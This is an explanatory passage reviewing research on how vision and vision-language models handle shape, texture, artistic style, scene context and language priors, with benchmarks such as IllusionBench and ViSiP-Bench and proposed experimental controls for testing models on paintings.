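CLIP relies on shape more than those networks did, but how much more depends on the version. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 80% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) reports only 54%, which is close to no preference, for the same architecture trained on LAION-80M, and 63% for the smaller ViT-B/32 trained on the same data. The gap between 80% and 54% suggests that the training data matters, although the studies may also have used different prompts.

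It is unclear why CLIP is biased toward shape. Size alone does not explain the bias, since the larger LAION model had the lower score. CLIP models with convolutional encoders also have it. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet weakened the bias, but *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that it survived when the fine-tuning used CLIP's contrastive objective. The paper suggests that aligning images with text encourages a model to use shape, but the experiment shows only that the objective preserves a bias CLIP already had. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides more direct evidence from ordinary image encoders. On a cue-conflict set made from a small version of ImageNet, encoders trained with language guidance relied more on shape than standard ones.

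A model can prefer shape and still make different mistakes from people. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared four networks with people on cue-conflict images. As shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%, error consistency with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195, which is still low. The CLIP model with a shape bias of 80% had an error consistency of 0.26 across 17 test sets.

A generative model's preference for shape or texture, and therefore its shape-bias score, also depends on the prompt. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) used prompts that directed models towards either shape or texture. These prompts shifted the answers with little effect on accuracy, and neutral prompts gave similar results to shape prompts. The models evidently had access to both kinds of information and used shape by default.

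### What the shape-bias score hides

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that shape bias, being a ratio, does not measure how well a model recognises shapes or textures. A model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can also rise because the model has become worse at recognising textures.

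The permitted answers matter too. On the cue-conflict images, CNNs trained on ImageNet identified an average of 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when they could choose any ImageNet class. When Kim and colleagues restricted them to preselected classes, as the usual test does, they identified 20% and 30%. The ratios of these averages are

$$\frac{4}{4 + 21} = 16\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20}{20 + 30} = 40\%.$$

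The same networks appear strongly biased towards texture by one calculation and only mildly biased by the other.

Even the human preference for shape may partly come from the images. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people often cannot identify a texture, they are unlikely to choose it over the shape.

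The team's replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows either a shape or a texture, taken from classes where that feature is distinctive. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. A model's score for each feature depends on how high it ranks the correct class among all its classes, so a model can do well on both.

Texture in the background also affects the score. In cue-conflict images, the elephant skin covers both the cat and the wall behind it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks as much as training on stylised images did. The networks had not changed, so a higher shape bias does not necessarily mean that a model represents shapes better.

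### Shapes hidden in scenes

Cue-conflict images and Stylized-ImageNet are also flawed as tests of shape perception because style transfer often damages the shape. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) notes that many of the images are unrecognisable even to people. One texture covers the whole picture, so the object loses its contrast with the background. The paper also criticises two style-transfer methods, AdaIN and that of Gatys and colleagues, for confusing shape with texture and reproducing fine textures poorly.

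Each image in the IllusionBench benchmark hides a shape in a realistic scene. For example, the houses and roads of a medieval village might form the outline of a turtle. Stable Diffusion generates the image from a description of the scene, while an add-on called ControlNet makes it follow the layout of a black-and-white shape. The benchmark has 32,505 images set in 11 kinds of scene, and the shapes come from 16 classes of objects, 21 brands with well-known logos and six broad categories of emoji.

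Sixty people identified 95.6% of the objects, 97.2% of the logos and 96.8% of the emoji categories in random samples. Hemmat and colleagues used these scores to check the images. They warn against comparing them directly with the models' scores, because the participants had seen instructions and worked examples.

The team tested 14 generative models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, using only shapes that each model could name from the plain black-and-white version. Most models named 10–30% of the hidden shapes, but all 14 exceeded 30% on Stylized-ImageNet. GPT-4o did best on all three parts. Guessing would get about 6% of the objects and 17% of the emoji categories right, so some of these scores are close to chance.

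On IllusionBench, nearly all the models named the scene more often than the shape. The benchmark scores the two separately, unlike the cue-conflict test, so a model could have named both. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt did not reliably help.

CLIP also did very badly without further training, except on museum scenes, where the hidden shape sometimes appears as a sculpture. Hemmat and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on its embeddings of five kinds of scene and tested them on six others. The best reached 22.4% accuracy, well above chance but low.

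Success on ordinary paintings therefore doesn't mean that a model can recognise a shape whatever it is made of. In a painting of a cat, the eyes and whiskers still look somewhat like eyes and whiskers, while the parts of an IllusionBench image are complete objects. A model might fail on these images because it can't represent the large outline, or because the small objects outweigh it. Testers could tell these causes apart by blurring or shrinking an image of a turtle made of houses until the houses disappear and the turtle remains.

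### Can a model name the style it sees?

A model can recognise a cat in a noisy photograph without recognising that the photograph is noisy. *Visual data-type understanding does not emerge from scaling vision-language models* (Udandarao, Burg and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can identify how an image has been altered. One test set contains 27 versions of each of 50 generated animal pictures, including cartoons, pencil sketches, rotations and noisy copies. A second set uses real photographs and, for the styles, pictures found on the web.

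The team tested 39 contrastive and generative models with between 100 million and 80 billion parameters. The score for each type of alteration $k$ was its informedness,

$$I_k = \text{TPR}_k - \text{FPR}_k,$$

where $\text{TPR}_k$ is the share of images of that type that the model labels correctly and $\text{FPR}_k$ is the share of other images to which it wrongly gives that label. A model that calls everything a cartoon scores 0 on cartoons, because both shares are 100%.

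The best contrastive model averaged 0.47 on the generated images and 0.50 on the others, while the best generative model averaged 0.22 and 0.25. The models were much better at identifying the animals, with an average score of 0.89. They recognised cartoons and sketches fairly well but were poor at recognising noise, rotation and changes in contrast, which are much simpler operations.

Captions offer a plausible explanation, since people often label a picture as a cartoon but rarely mention that a photograph is noisy. Udandarao and colleagues searched LAION's English captions for words describing each type, then checked 100 of the matching images by hand to estimate how many really showed it. Types with more genuine examples tended to have higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.56 on the generated images and 0.49 on the others.

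The team's fine-tuning experiment indicates that CLIP's image embeddings contain much of the information needed to recognize the types of alteration. This counts against the team's own suggestion that the embeddings lack this information, which is based on the fact that they cluster by animal and mostly not by type of alteration. The team trained CLIP on eight of the 27 types without changing its image encoder, and its score on those types rose from 0.45 to 0.78 on the generated images. The embeddings of the test images stayed the same, so the gain came from a change in how CLIP represented the descriptions. On the 19 types left out of training, the score rose only from 0.46 to 0.47.

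A wrong answer about style is thus weak evidence that the image encoder failed to encode the style. These results are from 2023, and the examples in *DistortBench* suggest that newer models may do better on some of the simple operations, such as rotation.

### Content, style and defects in paintings

*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on 1,521 works, mostly paintings, from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. CLIP first had to match each work with a short description, and then with one of the art styles in the collection. The table shows how often four versions of CLIP ranked the correct text first.

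| CLIP version | Correct description | Correct style |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.3% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50x64 | 82.8% | 34.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | 67.8% | 31.6% |
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 81.4% | 45.7% |

The difference is larger than it looks, because CLIP had far more descriptions than styles to choose from. The larger ResNet was much better than the smaller one at finding descriptions but no better at identifying styles. Many of the style errors were between related movements, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, which people without training in art history would also find hard to tell apart.

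The first task tests style as well as content. Asperti and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions and told it to include the style and period. The description of a Van Gogh self-portrait also names the artist. CLIP could have found some of the right descriptions partly by recognising the style or a famous work, so its accuracy on content alone may be lower.

The team also examined defects such as extra fingers in 953 AI-generated paintings. A linear model that used CLIP's embeddings to predict people's ratings of the defects explained almost none of the variation. CLIP also missed errors in content. When a prompt asked for two knights fighting on horseback and the painting showed only one, people marked it down, but CLIP did not seem to detect the missing knight.

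Asperti's later work showed that CLIP responds to some traces of the generator. However, a linear model, at least, can extract little information about visible defects from CLIP's embeddings, so a tester who uses CLIP to check painting renderings could easily overlook a missing object.

### Guessing from the scene

A harbour suggests a boat in a painting as much as in a photograph, so a model may get the right answer from the surroundings. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) measured how strongly models depend on scene context and text in the image, which they call cues, but they did not study texture or style.

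To measure reliance on scene context, they erased an object from a photograph and asked whether it was there. The control question asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the same edited image. For text, they compared a pasted label that names an absent object with one that names an object in the picture. In each case, reliance is the difference in error:

$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading cue}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{matched control}).$$

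For example, if a model wrongly reports an erased keyboard in 40% of desk scenes and an absent giraffe in 5%, its reliance on scene context is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Without the giraffe question as a control, a model that tends to answer yes to everything would appear to rely on context.

Mohammad and Younis used 100 edited photographs to measure how much open-weight models rely on pasted labels and on context, and compared the results with the models' failures on other images. Reliance on pasted labels predicted which models real stickers would mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across 30 models and 0.93 across nine that were not used to design the method. Reliance on context had a correlation of 0.78 with hallucination (reporting absent objects) on unedited COCO photographs, across 18 models. It was a weaker predictor on web images chosen to provoke hallucinations, where a model's general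 tendency to say yes predicted them better.

They then used reliance to choose models for new sets of images. A model's score is $E + Rd$, where $E$ is its error on ordinary questions, $R$ is its reliance on a cue, and $d$ is the share of questions on which that cue is misleading. Lower scores are better. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 0.4, while model B has 16% and 0.1. A is the better choice when the cue is misleading on fewer than 20% of the questions, and B is better above that. At 80%, the predicted errors are 42% for A and 24% for B.

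On new images from two photo collections, with 80% of the questions misleading, the model chosen by the method had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by ordinary error. The method brought no clear gain on COCO, where nearly all models answered most of the misleading questions correctly.

A model's reliance on one cue was a poor guide to its reliance on another. Models easily misled by scene context were not especially likely to be misled by text. Even between two kinds of text, the correlation was negative (−0.50), so models that relied more on text denying an object's presence tended to make fewer errors when stickers named a different object. Inferring a model's reliance on texture from its reliance on other cues would therefore be risky.

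The matched control could improve the cue-conflict test. A tester would use the same style-transfer program to give a photographed cat either elephant skin or another cat's fur. If a model makes errors on 35% of the elephant-skin images and 15% of the cat-fur images, the conflicting texture accounts for about 20 percentage points of error, because damage from style transfer should affect both versions and largely cancel out.

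### Answering from expectation

A model that answers in text may also ignore the picture and give the answer that the question makes most likely. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the expectations behind such answers language priors. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are unusual but possible, such as a square watermelon. The team used photographs from the web where it could find enough, and added generated images in photographic, anime, oil-painting and science-fiction styles.

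Every model first answers each question without the picture. This matters because models do not all have the same expectations, and a model may even expect the unusual answer. If $a_B$ is the answer without the picture, $a_V$ the answer with it and $a^*$ the correct answer, the prior adherence rate is

$$\text{PAR} = P(a_V = a_B \mid a_B \neq a^*).$$

It is the share of wrong guesses that the model repeats after receiving the picture. The next table shows this rate and the accuracy on the same questions, both in percent, for six of the 24 models.

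| Model | Repeats its wrong guess | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 28.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7 | 51.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72.1 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5 got about 30% of these questions wrong. On 26% of all the questions, its wrong answer was the same one it had given without the picture. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, that figure would have been only about 10%. All models had the most trouble with scientific and mathematical expectations. In one example, a boy in the picture had written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he had written, most of the leading models gave the correct result of the sum, 114.

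Larger models were mostly better at resisting their expectations in the tests by Ma and colleagues, who nonetheless conclude that size does not help. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the adherence rate fell from 63.2% with 3 billion parameters to 37.0% with 72 billion. It also fell with every increase in size in the other open families, apart from a negligible rise between the two largest InternVL3 models. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step instead raised its rate from 42.7% to 47.7%.

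A high adherence rate has two possible causes. The model may perceive the square watermelon but answer according to its expectation anyway, or it may fail to make out the shape and guess. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of overriding when they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences about unusual but real situations, without any pictures. Its adherence rate fell to 35.1% and its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.0%. Text alone is unlikely to have improved the model's visual perception, so in many of these cases it probably already had the visual information it needed. The training could also have made the model more likely to give unusual answers in general, but the number of questions it got right without the picture rose only from 147 to 154.

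The published results do not separate the four visual styles, so they do not show whether models rely more on expectation when the image is a painting. Models might do so if brushwork makes the details less certain.

### Separating the explanations

Each explanation of a result on paintings has at least one rival, and a tester can often separate them with one additional condition:

| Result | Explanation | Rival explanation | Control |
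|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The model does not need photographic texture | It has seen many paintings | Train without renditions, or compare familiar and unfamiliar styles |
| Success | It recognises the object | It infers the object from the scene | Erase the object and render the scene again |
| Failure | It perceives paintings poorly | The rendering has lost the detail | Ask people about the same rendering |
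| Failure | It perceives paintings poorly | It answers from expectation | Ask without the picture, then change the correct answer |

Retraining provides the clearest evidence about familiarity. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP, it became much worse at recognising renditions but did not fail completely, so both explanations of success are partly right, at least for small CLIP models. A tester cannot retrain a closed model but can compare its accuracy on oil paintings with its accuracy on a style invented for the test. The two styles should be equally hard for people, and the tester should check that the new one preserves as much texture. If the model does equally well on both, familiarity with oil paintings is unlikely to explain its success.

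For questions about whether an object is present, the tester can erase the object and ask again. If the model still reports a boat in the painted harbour after the boat is erased, its earlier correct answer is weak evidence that it can recognise painted boats. The tester also has to repeat the test on the original photograph, because only a difference between the two results would show that painting makes the model depend more on the scene.

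The human control is more reliable for showing that a detail survived in the painting than for showing that it was lost. If people can answer a question from the painting and the model cannot, the detail needed to answer it has survived. If people fail too, the painting may still contain information that a model could use, as the photographs covered with geometric shapes in LAION-C did.

Suppose people count three cups in the painting of the kitchen table, but the model answers "two" both with and without the picture. To tell whether the cause is poor perception or expectation, the tester can make versions with one, two and four cups. A model that always answers "two" is ignoring the number of cups, while one whose answers rise with the number but are often slightly off is using the picture and counting badly.

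A constant answer doesn't show whether the model could see the cups. To find out, the tester can crop the painting around each cup and ask the model what the object is. If the model recognises every cup in isolation, brushwork alone cannot explain the miscount. If it fails on the crops but succeeds on matching crops of the photograph, the painted style is a much more likely cause.
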